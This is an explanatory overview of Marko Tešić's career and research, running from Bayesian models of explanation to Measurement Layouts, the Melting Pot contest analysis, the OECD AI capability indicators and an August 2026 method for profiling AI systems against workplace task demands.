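# Marko Tešić: career and research, from the psychology of explanation to AI evaluation

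## Education, posts and collaborators

Marko Tešić is a cognitive scientist and a Senior AI Analyst at the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He trained in philosophy, took a doctorate in psychology on how explanations and arguments change what people believe, and then went to the University of Cambridge to work on measuring what AI systems can do. Much of his work on both human reasoning and AI evaluation uses the same mathematics for inferring something hidden from something observed, which he was already using as a philosopher. He did most of this research with co-authors.

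### Career

Tešić has a BA in philosophy and an MA in logic and philosophy of science, according to his biography on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

Tešić (2017) used that training in an early paper, *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*. Philosophers of science say that one theory reduces to another when it follows from it, as the gas laws follow from the mechanics of moving particles. The derivation needs bridge laws, which connect the vocabulary of the two theories (temperature with the average kinetic energy of the particles, for example). Foad Dizadji-Bahmani, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann had used a Bayesian network, a diagram with probabilities attached, to argue that after a reduction the evidence for either theory also supports the other. Tešić accepted their conclusion but objected to their probabilities, which make the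 linking versions of the two theories entail each other and so rule out the partial reductions that their own account allows. He instead gave the bridge law its own place in the network, with its own probability. Evidence for either theory then still supports the other, and he proved that this support gets stronger as a scientist's confidence in the bridge law rises, other things being equal. In the paper, which was forthcoming in the journal *Synthese*, Tešić gave his affiliation as the Center for Advanced Studies at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich.

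Tešić did his doctorate in the Department of Psychological Sciences at Birkbeck, University of London. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Explanation and argument* (Tešić, 2020), he thanks his supervisor, Ulrike Hahn, and his second supervisor, David Lagnado, and names Alice Liefgreen as a collaborator on three of the experiments. He received funding from the department, the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and BARD, a project whose software writes plain-language reports on what a Bayesian network implies.

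Tešić began working on AI in his next post, a postdoctoral fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering under its UK IC ("intelligence community") scheme. He studied how explanations of an AI system's predictions affect people's beliefs. He very probably held the fellowship at Birkbeck, because *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) lists Birkbeck as the address for both him and Hahn and acknowledges a fellowship from the Academy that he held at the time. The paper came out in December 2022, so he probably moved to Cambridge around the end of that year or later.

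At Cambridge, Tešić was a research associate in the Kinds of Intelligence programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The programme studies AI alongside the minds of humans and other animals. An early membership list includes philosophers, psychologists, a computer scientist and two professors of robotics or robot ethics. The Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation provided funding. The centre's *Kinds of intelligence* page lists projects including an "Atlas of Intelligences", which covers hagfish, magpies and bee colonies, and RECOG-AI, which dealt with robust ways of evaluating the cognitive capabilities of AI. RECOG-AI ran from 2021 to 2023 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to the centre's *Marko Tesic* page, his job was to explore AI's cognitive capabilities and translate them into the cognitive requirements of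 human jobs, working with occupational psychologists and the OECD, which advises governments on economic policy.

He has since left for DSIT, but some of the university's web pages are out of date. CHIA's *Marko Tešić*, a profile at Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, still lists him as a research associate. So does the heading above his CSaP biography, although the text beneath it lists him at DSIT. The best evidence for the move is an August 2026 technical report, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), which gives his affiliation as DSIT and everyone else's as Cambridge. A September 2025 paper still lists him at Cambridge. He most likely changed jobs between those two dates, though affiliations on papers can be some months out of date.

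At DSIT he works on how AI affects labour markets and the economy. According to CSaP, he models its effects on productivity and workforce changes, assesses AI adoption, and supports policy on adoption and AI skills. This work is related to his Cambridge research, in which he compared AI systems with the requirements of particular job tasks.

### Collaborators

Hahn, the most important of the Birkbeck collaborators, is a psychologist who works on judgment, decision-making and the rationality of everyday argument, and directs Birkbeck's Centre for Cognition, Computation and Modelling. The publication list on Birkbeck's *Prof Ulrike Hahn* includes two decades of work that treats an ordinary argument as evidence, which should make a claim more or less probable by some amount. It also includes three papers with Tešić from 2022 and 2023, which cover AI explanations, the relation between argument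 and explanation, and how far the effect of an explanation depends on the reliability of the person who gives it.

Lagnado, a psychologist at University College London, studies causal reasoning. He worked with Tešić and Liefgreen on explaining away, the drop in the probability of one cause of an event once another cause is known to have occurred.

The Cambridge group had a different mix of skills. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor of computer science in Valencia who is also affiliated with Cambridge, worked with Tešić on inferring what AI systems can do from their scores, including with Measurement Layouts, a family of Bayesian models built for this. Lucy Cheke came to AI from the study of learning and memory in animals and children. Cheke's conference speaker biography (OECD, *Lucy Cheke*) describes an interest in the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance", which is also a fair description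 of what the group wanted from AI tests. Hernández-Orallo and Cheke both co-authored the August 2026 report.

Its first author, Jonathan Prunty, has a doctorate in developmental psychology. According to CHIA's *Jonathan Prunty*, he designs cognitive assessments for AI systems and compares the systems with people on tasks relevant to the workplace. John Burden is a computer scientist and co-director of the Kinds of Intelligence programme. CHIA's *John Burden* lists evaluation frameworks for AI among his main interests. Burden, Tešić and Hernández-Orallo also wrote a survey of the rival approaches to AI evaluation with Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who trained as a statistician and works on predicting where AI systems will succeed and fail.

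### Causal Bayesian networks

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, used to work out how evidence should change belief. Each node stands for something that may or may not be the case. An arrow from one node to another means that the first is a cause of the second, and no trail of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Tešić introduces the idea in the thesis with just two nodes, infection with the COVID-19 virus and the result of a PCR test, and one arrow from the virus to the test. This network needs three numbers: how probable the infection was before the test, how often the test comes out positive in infected people, and how often it does so in everyone else. Bayes' theorem combines them:

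P(virus | positive) = P(virus) × P(positive | virus) / P(positive)

Suppose that the infection had a probability of 10% beforehand, and that the test is positive for 80% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. True positives then make up 8% of all cases and false positives 4.5%, so 12.5% of results are positive, and the probability of infection given a positive result is 8 / 12.5, or 64%. This calculation reasons from effect to cause, but the network can also be used to reason from cause to effect. Because the first positive result makes infection much more likely, the probability that a second test on the same person will be positive rises from 12.5% to 53%.

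The network has an arrow from the virus to each test but none between the two tests. The missing arrow means that if a doctor knew for certain that the patient was infected, learning the first result would not change the chance of the second being positive, which would be 80% either way. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and it greatly reduces how many probabilities are needed. With three tests and one virus, a full table of every possible combination takes 15 numbers, while the network takes seven. With a dozen or more variables, many of the probabilities in the full table would be practically impossible to estimate.

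Psychologists can also use the network as a standard for judging people's reasoning. Because it follows the rules of probability, an experimenter can describe a situation to people, ask them how likely various things are, and compare their answers with the calculated probabilities. This works best when there is little doubt about how to draw the diagram, because someone who pictures the causes differently may reason well and still give a "wrong" answer.

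### Performance, capability and demand

In the Cambridge work, performance is how well a system did on a particular set of tasks. A capability is a lasting property of the system, inferred from its performance, that determines which tasks it can do. A demand is what a task requires of a given capability.

Prunty and colleagues use a high jumper to explain the difference between capability and performance. If we know that an athlete can clear any bar up to two metres and reliably fails above that height, we can predict what will happen at three metres, even if the athlete has never tried it. But if we know only that the athlete cleared 85% of all attempts, we can predict very little about the next jump unless we also know how high the bars were. An athlete who mostly faced bars at knee height could have the same 85% as an Olympic finalist. In this example, two metres is the capability, 85%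 is the performance, and the height of the bar is the demand. A score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, has the same problem. We can use it to estimate roughly how a model will do on more questions of the same kind, but not to explain why it got some of them wrong or to predict how it will do on work that differs from the test.

They argue that, in practice, predictability matters more than the score. If an organisation can identify which demands make a system fail, it can keep the system away from those tasks or put a person in charge of them. A system with a higher score but unpredictable failures may be less useful, because somebody has to check everything it produces.

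Prunty and colleagues call the analogy simplistic, and it makes the method look better than it is. Anyone can measure the height of a bar with a tape, but reasoning and memory have no agreed units. A high jump also tests more or less one ability, while a question in an AI benchmark may require several, and a wrong answer does not show which was missing.

The high jump also gives an example of explaining away, which Tešić had studied with Lagnado and Liefgreen. A jumper may fail because they are weak or because the bar is high, and once we learn that the bar was at three metres, we have much less reason to think the jumper is weak. The same reasoning applies to test scores, so a list of right and wrong answers is a poor guide to what a system can do without a record of how demanding each question was.

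## Measuring the capabilities of AI systems

Psychologists, economists and security specialists now evaluate AI systems alongside AI researchers, and they often use the same words for different things. A regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" usually wants to know whether a system is safe to release, while a company may only want to know whether it can take over a particular task. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) tried to map these approaches to evaluation in the survey *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, on which Tešić is one of three joint first authors.

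### Six kinds of evaluation

The authors collected over 125 papers and annotated each one on 11 dimensions covering its goals, methods and culture. The goals include what the evaluators wanted to measure, such as performance, fairness, safety or cost, and whether they reported an average or a worst case. The methods include where the tasks came from and whether the paper reports raw results or uses them to estimate something that can't be observed directly. Culture covers who did the evaluation, why, and in which discipline. The authors used these annotations to identify six paradigms.

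| Paradigm | What evaluators do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Give many systems the same standard tasks and compare their scores | 72 | 57% |
| Exploratory | Form a hypothesis about how a system behaves and design tasks to test it | 18 | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Use scores to estimate hidden properties, such as capabilities | 15 | 12% |
| Safety "evals" | Try to provoke harmful behaviour, or look for dangerous capabilities | 13 | 10% |
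| Formal testing and verification | Seek guarantees about how a system will behave | 10 | 7.9% |
| Real-world impact | Run trials to find out what changes when people use a system | 4 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a few papers fit more than one paradigm.

The Cambridge work on capabilities is construct-oriented. In their survey, Burden and colleagues say that measurements of this kind can hold up better when the test questions change and can apply more readily to real use, but they do not test this claim. The approach takes a lot of work, because evaluators have to know the domain well and build a detailed mathematical model of how a capability affects the results. It also relies on theories of human psychology, which may not suit general-purpose AI systems.

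The percentages describe the papers the authors collected and are a poor guide to the size of each paradigm in the field. The authors wanted a representative picture, not a complete catalogue, and concentrated on the last five years. They warn that current interest in language models may have inflated the share of benchmarking, but they also deliberately looked for papers that differed from one another, which would tend to reduce it. They acknowledge that annotators could disagree, because it is hard to distinguish breaking an average down by category from modelling how performance depends on the task, which is one of the differences between benchmarking and construct-oriented work.

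### Measurement Layouts

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) criticise single average scores mainly for hiding the pattern of results across tasks that can explain a failure. They give the example of an agent in a 3D world that has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls. The agent needs object permanence (it must act as though the reward still exists when out of sight), enough memory to keep track of the right wall, and the ability to navigate there. If it fails, any of the three could be to blame. But if it does well on other tasks that demand a lot of memory and navigation, the problem is probably object permanence, and we can expect the agent to fail elsewhere when objects disappear from view.

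Reporting a separate average for each category of task doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another may not be better at the second, because the questions there may be easier.

A Measurement Layout is a Bayesian network that uses the pattern. The evaluator first annotates every task with its demands, such as the reward's distance and size, and then specifies how demands and capabilities combine to produce a score. Usually the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as the capability increases relative to the demand. If a task needs several capabilities and none can make up for another, the model multiplies the separate chances.

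A computer then works backwards from the scores to the capabilities, as a doctor does from a test result to an infection. The output is a capability profile, with a range of plausible values for each capability. To predict the result on a new task, the evaluator annotates the task's demands and runs the network forwards.

A layout takes the demands of the tasks as given and needs results from only one system. Item response theory, the standard method in educational testing, usually estimates each question's difficulty from the results of a whole population of test-takers, so adding new test-takers can change everybody's estimates. This is awkward in AI, where new systems appear all the time.

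Burden and colleagues tried the method on 68 entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents had to find rewards in a 3D arena. They used 69 simple tasks to estimate each agent's navigation ability, visual ability, any preference for left or right, and noise level. The estimates were often imprecise. One agent that succeeded on 54% of tasks had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50, with a standard deviation of 1.08, on a scale that ended at 5.3. But for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout predicted results on held-out tasks better than the agent's average did.

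Nobody knew the real abilities of those agents, so the researchers also ran a test with known answers. One team invented 30 artificial agents and simulated their results on a battery of object-permanence tasks. Another team tried to infer the agents' profiles without knowing how the first had made them, and described about 75% of the agents correctly. It failed to spot the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the layout had no variable for the type of task. Researchers can therefore use a layout to find only the explanations that its designers have thought of. Burden and colleagues make a similar point, and call the need for detailed domain knowledge and good test batteries the method's biggest challenge.

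Tešić did not co-write the 2023 paper, but he, Burden, Voudouris and Hernández-Orallo presented a half-day tutorial on the method at the 2024 conference of AAAI, one of the main academic societies for AI (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024).

### Assessors

Evaluators who only need a prediction can get one more easily from an assessor, a separate model that learns from past results to predict how an AI system will score on a task. It takes descriptions of the system and the task, and returns a probability for each possible score. Evaluators can build an assessor with ordinary machine learning, without specifying how capabilities and demands interact. A common choice is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

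Tešić and colleagues want more than an assessor because an assessor does not estimate capabilities. XGBoost gives little insight into why it predicts a failure. Logistic regression, a simpler method, gives each task feature a weight, but the weights depend on which tasks are in the test. A capability should stay the same whichever tasks the evaluator picks, just as a high jumper's limit doesn't depend on the heights of the bars in one competition. A flexible assessor may also predict that a system will succeed at low and high levels of a demand but fail in between, which would be strange for a capability.

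In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that people across the field routinely conflate capabilities with observed performance, and that evaluators rarely specify what quantity they are trying to measure.

The argument is sound, but a layout avoids the problem only if its demands and formula are roughly right. If they are wrong, its "capabilities" may also change with the choice of tasks, and they will be more misleading than an assessor's weights because they look like facts about the system.

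### The Melting Pot study

Tešić's first-author study applies the method to Melting Pot, a Google DeepMind test suite in which groups of agents share a simple game world. Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues designed the suite to test how agents cope with new social situations (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). These situations seem to require an understanding of things like trust, forgiveness and deception.

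In a 2023 public contest based on the suite, teams prepared agents for four game worlds. In one of these, Clean Up, players want to harvest apples, but some have to spend time cleaning a river. The organisers then mixed each team's agents with unfamiliar agents in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Each team's agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The score was the average reward of the team's own agents, and the other agents' rewards did not count.

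Tešić also co-wrote the organisers' report on the contest, *Melting Pot Contest* by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), which includes an earlier set of capability profiles for eight entries. The five researchers who wrote the 2025 study all co-wrote this report.

The organisers had marked which of 16 cooperative demands were present in each scenario. Tešić and colleagues removed three that appeared in exactly the same scenarios as others. A demand that makes a task harder should correlate negatively with scores, so they also removed six that did not. The remaining seven were reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, dealing with newcomers and being a visitor.

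They then fitted a separate layout to each of 26 entries. Every layout has one ability for each demand and a "base chance", which stands in for the ability whenever a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one per demand: the ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is not. In symbols:

Λᵢ = ∏ⱼ [(1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ]

Here Λᵢ is the expected score in scenario i, on a scale from 0 to 1. θⱼ is the entry's ability to meet demand j, ρ is its base chance, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if scenario i has demand j and 0 if it doesn't.

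An entry with a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.21, in a scenario where reciprocity is the only demand. With no demand present, its expected score is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The base chance is therefore not the expected score in an undemanding scenario, although the paper describes it as the probability of success there. Because the formula raises the base chance to the seventh power in that case, small differences in base chance become large differences in score.

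The higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios without the seven demands. They were better than weaker entries at some cooperative abilities, but several low scorers did better on reciprocity, convention following or dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams may have gained much of their lead in scenarios where cooperation didn't help, and so exploited a weakness in the contest.

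The contest report has more direct evidence for this. The winning team wrote a fixed set of rules for each game world instead of training its agents. In one world, its agents first followed a set routine of turning and firing a beam to recognise one another, then tried to attack the strangers. Trivedi and colleagues also found that the strangers often did badly when playing with high-scoring teams. These observations come from videos, the agents' rules and the strangers' rewards, so they do not depend on the layout's assumptions.

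### How much the profiles can show

Tešić and colleagues kept only the demands that correlated negatively with scores, which makes the base chance hard to interpret. "No demand present" means that none of the seven remaining demands was present. The discarded demands include flexibility and defence, so an entry could have a high base chance because it was good at those. Tešić and colleagues accept that the discarded demands might represent important capabilities if their coding were reversed, but say they had too little data to try this.

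The finding about low scorers has a more serious problem, which the paper does not list among its limitations. An ability in this model partly measures how far an entry's score falls when a demand appears, and a weak entry's score has less room to fall. The paper estimates a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416 for Team 1's best entry, which had the highest score in the contest. An entry from Team 10, one of the eight weakest, has a base chance of 0.760 and a reciprocity ability of 0.651. It therefore looks much better at reciprocity, but in a scenario where reciprocity is the only demand, the formula gives Team 1's entry an expected score of about 0.14 and Team 10's about 0.13.

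If both entries had scored exactly 0.14 in the scenarios that call for reciprocity, the model would still put the reciprocity ability of an entry with Team 1's base chance at about 0.41 and that of an entry with Team 10's at about 0.73. The profiles therefore show that the low scorers' results depended less on whether the scenario demanded cooperation, not that the low scorers cooperated better.

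The duplicated demands also make the results harder to interpret. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism all occur in the same scenarios, and so do teaching and sanctioning. Removing the duplicates is sensible, but it makes the name of the remaining ability arbitrary, so an entry's "teaching" ability could just as well be its response to sanctions. Some demands also occur in only a handful of scenarios, which leaves wide margins of error. Tešić and colleagues give this as a possible reason why the entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness and time pressure. They recommend that future contests use more distinct demands and spread them over more scenarios.

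They show profiles only for entries where the layout's R² was above 0.25, meaning that it accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on the test data. Leaving out profiles with little predictive power is reasonable, but the threshold is low, because up to three-quarters of the variation can remain unexplained. They suggest that for the excluded entries, the demands were not informative enough or something else was driving performance. Either could also be true, to a lesser degree, of the entries they included.

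The test of prediction was fairly easy as well. Most entries played each scenario 80 times, and the authors averaged the scores in blocks of five, which gives 16 scores per scenario and 816 in total. They trained the layout on 653 of these and tested it on the other 163. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, they cannot have held out whole scenarios, so they probably split the scores at random. If so, the result mostly shows that a layout can predict further rounds of scenarios it was trained on.

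The test in the earlier contest report was harder because it used one score per scenario and held out a tenth of the scenarios. The average squared error over eight entries was 0.042 when the prediction was simply the entry's own average, 0.025 for the layout and 0.012 for an XGBoost assessor. This is better evidence that the annotations carry over to new scenarios, but the test was still small, with only about five held-out scenarios per entry, repeated three times. The assessor also had an advantage because it was trained on all eight entries together, while each layout was fitted to only one. In the 2025 study, the more flexible assessors were only slightly more accurate than the layouts, so using a model that provides an explanation reduced accuracy much less there than in the contest.

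These findings all come from a single test suite. Tešić and colleagues say the method should be easy to adapt if someone annotates the new scenarios properly. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), which Tešić co-authored, did this for another contest. The agents in that contest used a language model to haggle, organise strikes and negotiate alliances in text. The designers tagged the demands before the contest began, so the results could not influence the annotations.

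In that study, persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from a simple baseline agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model from 2024, so their profiles are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The layout predicted about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost. For some agents, neither the layout nor the assessors predicted better than the agent's own average. Smith and colleagues again dropped the tags that were not associated with lower scores.

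## Matching AI capabilities to the demands of jobs

At Cambridge, Tešić studied which job tasks an AI system can do, given its capabilities. According to CSaP, the OECD supported this research, which aimed to understand shifts in the labour market. Answering the question requires measuring the AI system and the work in comparable terms. The OECD has produced its own version from published evidence and expert judgement. Tešić and four Cambridge researchers instead used test results and a survey of workers, and published their method in August 2026.

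### The OECD's indicators and exposure measure

On 3 June 2025 the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that describe what the best AI systems can do. Six cover mental and social abilities: language; problem solving; creativity; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking); and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 is for problems that AI has already solved, and a system at level 5 could simulate every aspect of the human ability. The OECD placed current systems between levels 2 and 3. GPT-4o, for example, is at level 3 for language, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*.

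The OECD chose to rate AI on abilities rather than tasks because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, and most need several skills that AI may acquire at different speeds. Its experts used formal tests where they could. Creativity and social interaction have few such tests, so those ratings depend more on judgement. The experts finalised all the ratings in November 2024, and the OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

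Tešić had a minor part in this. The OECD thanks him and Cheke among 33 experts who gave "reviews or advice", and it gives Tešić the same credit in its technical report (OECD, 2025). Hernández-Orallo is among the experts who developed the indicators.

In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI. *The OECD AI exposure measure* introduces an index of the gap between the levels an occupation requires and the levels AI has reached. For example, the OECD tentatively judges that adapting lessons to different students requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, so an AI system at level 3 in language is two levels short on that scale.

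The index covers about 900 occupations. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), office and administrative support has a gap of only 0.8, while community and social service occupations have the largest, at 6.4. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing, finance and parts of management, so the age of the ratings matters a great deal. The project team listed on the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page does not include Tešić.

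The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, so a small gap does not mean that the jobs will disappear. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in who uses AI for what.

### Why predictable failure matters

Prunty and colleagues wrote their August 2026 report for organisations deciding which tasks to automate, which to leave to people and which to share between people and AI. In their acknowledgements, they thank the consultancy Accenture for supporting the work and do not mention the OECD.

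They care more about whether a system's failures are predictable than about a high average score. For example, suppose a firm has 1,000 letters to answer. One system gets 90% of them right, but its mistakes could be anywhere, so somebody has to check all 1,000. Another gets only 80% right, but all its mistakes are among 250 letters that require planning several steps ahead. The firm can give those 250 to its staff and send the system's answers to the other 750 unchecked, so the system with the lower score saves more work.

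This is convincing when mistakes are serious and fairly common. If mistakes are minor, or rare enough to ignore, nobody needs to check the letters and the option with the higher average is better. The firm also has to know in advance which letters are difficult. Prunty and colleagues warn against relying on intuition for this, because AI systems have uneven abilities that don't resemble a person's.

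Economists usually estimate AI's effect on jobs by asking experts or a language model whether AI could do each task, or by looking at what people already use AI for. Prunty and colleagues object that opinions about AI go out of date with each new model, and that records of use only cover what today's systems already do. They would rather ask people about their own work, which changes much more slowly than AI models do. A customer service manager can describe what the job involves without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

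They accept that the manager can only describe what the work demands of a human. Programmers, for example, rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, while in the authors' view AI systems often write code by statistical pattern matching. A system might therefore do well at a task without an ability that people need for it.

### Rating the demands of test questions

The first of the method's three stages is to profile the AI systems. Prunty and colleagues chose 18 capabilities from cognitive science, such as working memory, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people want and believe). For each, they wrote a rubric for rating how much of it a task demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that only a small minority of people could meet). For theory of mind, solving a Sudoku alone rates 0, and recognising that someone hitting a coconut with a rock wants the food inside rates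 1.

The rating method comes from ADeLe, a framework that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Prunty was a co-author. In ADeLe, experts write the rubrics and a language model applies them, because most AI benchmarks don't record what each question demands and human experts could not rate tens of thousands of questions in a reasonable time. ADeLe also has 18 rubrics, but they cover different things. The list in *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ADeLe ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, includes five kinds of knowledge, such as natural science and social science. Prunty and colleagues wanted basic abilities that employers take for granted in any adult but can't assume in a machine.

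The researchers assembled 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate every question on all 18 capabilities. The two models hardly agreed on attention and inhibitory control (a rank correlation of 0.09) or on prospective memory, the ability to remember to do what you had planned (−0.03). The researchers dropped both capabilities, which left 16.

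They then merged capabilities whose demands tended to rise and fall together across the questions. If nearly every question that needs a lot of planning also needs a lot of mental simulation, wrong answers can't show which of the two a system lacks. This produced eight dimensions, of which four are single capabilities and four are groups. A group's demand is the average of its members' demands. The groups reflect which demands occur together in these benchmarks, and the same demands may not occur together at work. For example, planning and spatial reasoning are in the same group, so each system gets a single estimated level for both, although a warehouse and an office may need them in very different proportions.

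Using language models to rate the questions that test language models is circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies a rubric written by people and is not itself being tested. This is only partly true of their study, because Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems they profiled. They also cite earlier research in which model judges agreed with human experts, but in their own study they measured agreement between the two rater models, which could make the same mistakes.

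Agreement was also modest for some of the capabilities they kept. For working memory, the rank correlation was 0.39, and the two ratings differed by an average of 0.93 levels. They point out that even where agreement was weaker, the models were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. But for the two capabilities they rejected, the figures were 79% and 82%. Most ratings fall within a narrow range, so two raters can easily be within a level of each other without agreeing on which questions are harder.

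### Profiles of six AI systems

A Measurement Layout, the kind of Bayesian model Tešić used in the Melting Pot study, then estimates each system's profile from its right and wrong answers. For each dimension a question needs, the model subtracts the demand from the system's level. It combines these differences with a rule that gives the lowest difference the most influence. If a system is three levels above one demand and one level below another, the rule gives −0.33, whereas a plain average would give +1. The model adds a constant to the result and converts it into the probability of a correct answer.

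Before profiling real systems, the researchers tried the method on 20 synthetic agents. They gave each one a known profile, simulated its answers and estimated the profile from those answers alone. The correlation between the true and estimated levels averaged 0.84 across the eight dimensions and was at least 0.76 on each.

The overall level of a profile was harder to recover than its shape, because raising every level by one and lowering the constant by one leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12 when each agent had its own constant, but 0.98 when all the agents shared one. The researchers therefore fitted the six real systems together with a shared constant. This loses part of the advantage that Measurement Layouts have over item response theory, because adding a new system may now shift the levels of all the others.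 They warn against comparing levels from separate fits.

The synthetic test was easier than the blind one in the 2023 study of object permanence, because the same model produced the answers and interpreted them. The authors acknowledge that the test shows the method works if its assumptions hold, but not whether real systems meet those assumptions. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because 18 of the 48 estimates for the real systems fall outside the synthetic agents' range of levels, which was about 1.1 to 4.6.

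The six real systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly (73.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest (44.8%). The table shows the average level of the six systems on each dimension and the profiles of two of them.

| Dimension | Capabilities in the group | Average of six | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o mini |
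|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | – | 5.59 | 6.25 | 5.73 |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, emotion perception and empathy | 4.08 | 4.79 | 4.18 |
| Language | – | 4.02 | 5.03 | 4.93 |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition | 3.70 | 4.90 | 2.21 |
| Episodic memory (past events) | – | 3.23 | 2.67 | 2.98 |
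| Action planning and simulation | Planning, procedural memory, mental simulation, spatial reasoning | 1.99 | 4.25 | 0.03 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning, seeing what things can be used for | 1.22 | 1.44 | 2.05 |
| Object permanence | – | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The systems were generally strong on facts, language and social cognition, and weak on planning, causal reasoning and object permanence. The two Gemini 3 models were well ahead of most others in integrating information but had no great lead in knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of every other system in planning, where the next best, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, scored only about 2.3 or 2.4.

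Comparing systems on one dimension is safer than comparing dimensions. Prunty and colleagues say that a demand of 4 on working memory is not necessarily as hard as a demand of 4 on theory of mind. But the model treats a step on any scale as equally important, and the finding that all six systems are better at facts than at planning depends on comparing the scales. The raw scores for the two differ much less, averaging 59.0% on questions that need semantic memory and 57.3% on those that need action planning, largely because nearly all the questions need both.

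The estimate of Gemini 2.5 Flash's semantic memory looks wrong. At 2.95, it is about half that of GPT-4o mini, an older model. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have a strange gap in its knowledge, or the layout may have lowered the estimate because of failures that had some other cause. Holding out some of the questions, predicting each system's answers from its profile and comparing them with the actual answers would be a good check. Prunty and colleagues do not report such a test, although their case for profiles depends on being able to predict failures.

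The researchers do not say when they ran their tests, but the report came out in August 2026, and Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Five of the six systems were cheaper versions of their developers' models. The researchers also tested them mainly on text and without the tools, external memory and planning software that companies now add to them. These additions may make up for the weaknesses in the table. For instance, a program that keeps track of things in the background in effect supplies object permanence. The levels are therefore a poor guide to what a company could buy today, though the researchers can repeat the procedure with newer systems and better tests.

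### What workers say their jobs need

For the second stage, the researchers surveyed workers in six broad domains, including warehouses and customer service. They recruited some through companies and most through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After removing incomplete and careless responses, they had 410 participants, of whom 139 worked in administration and only 33 in manufacturing, maintenance or repair.

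Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, problem solving and building rapport. After learning what the 18 capabilities meant and taking a quiz on them, they designed a "robot helper" for each activity. They picked the five capabilities the helper would need most and divided 100 points among them. Averaging the points gives each capability a weight for each activity.

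Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top in every domain. People in manual jobs also rated checking and using tools as highly important, and those in hospitality and sales rated building rapport highly. For every activity, most of the points went to planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory. Analytical work got extra points for pattern recognition, and social work for social abilities.

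The company and online groups gave similar weights for most activities. The correlation was 0.99 for using a computer but only 0.23 for coding. Only one of the 70 people in the two manual domains came from a participating company, so the survey provides little evidence about whether the groups would agree on manual work.

People may also overlook abilities that they use without noticing. Few respondents chose object permanence, although warehouse workers need to know that boxes still exist when they are out of sight. Respondents could choose only five capabilities per activity, which makes such omissions more likely. A company could therefore give almost no weight to an ability that a job requires and its AI system lacks.

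### Suitability scores

The last stage combines the profiles with the weights. Prunty and colleagues give every original capability the level of its group, then take a weighted average of the levels. Consider an invented activity in which workers give 30 points to planning, 20 each to semantic memory and working memory, and 15 each to language and causal reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the calculation is:

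0.30 × 4.25 + 0.20 × 6.25 + 0.20 × 4.90 + 0.15 × 5.03 + 0.15 × 1.44 = 4.48

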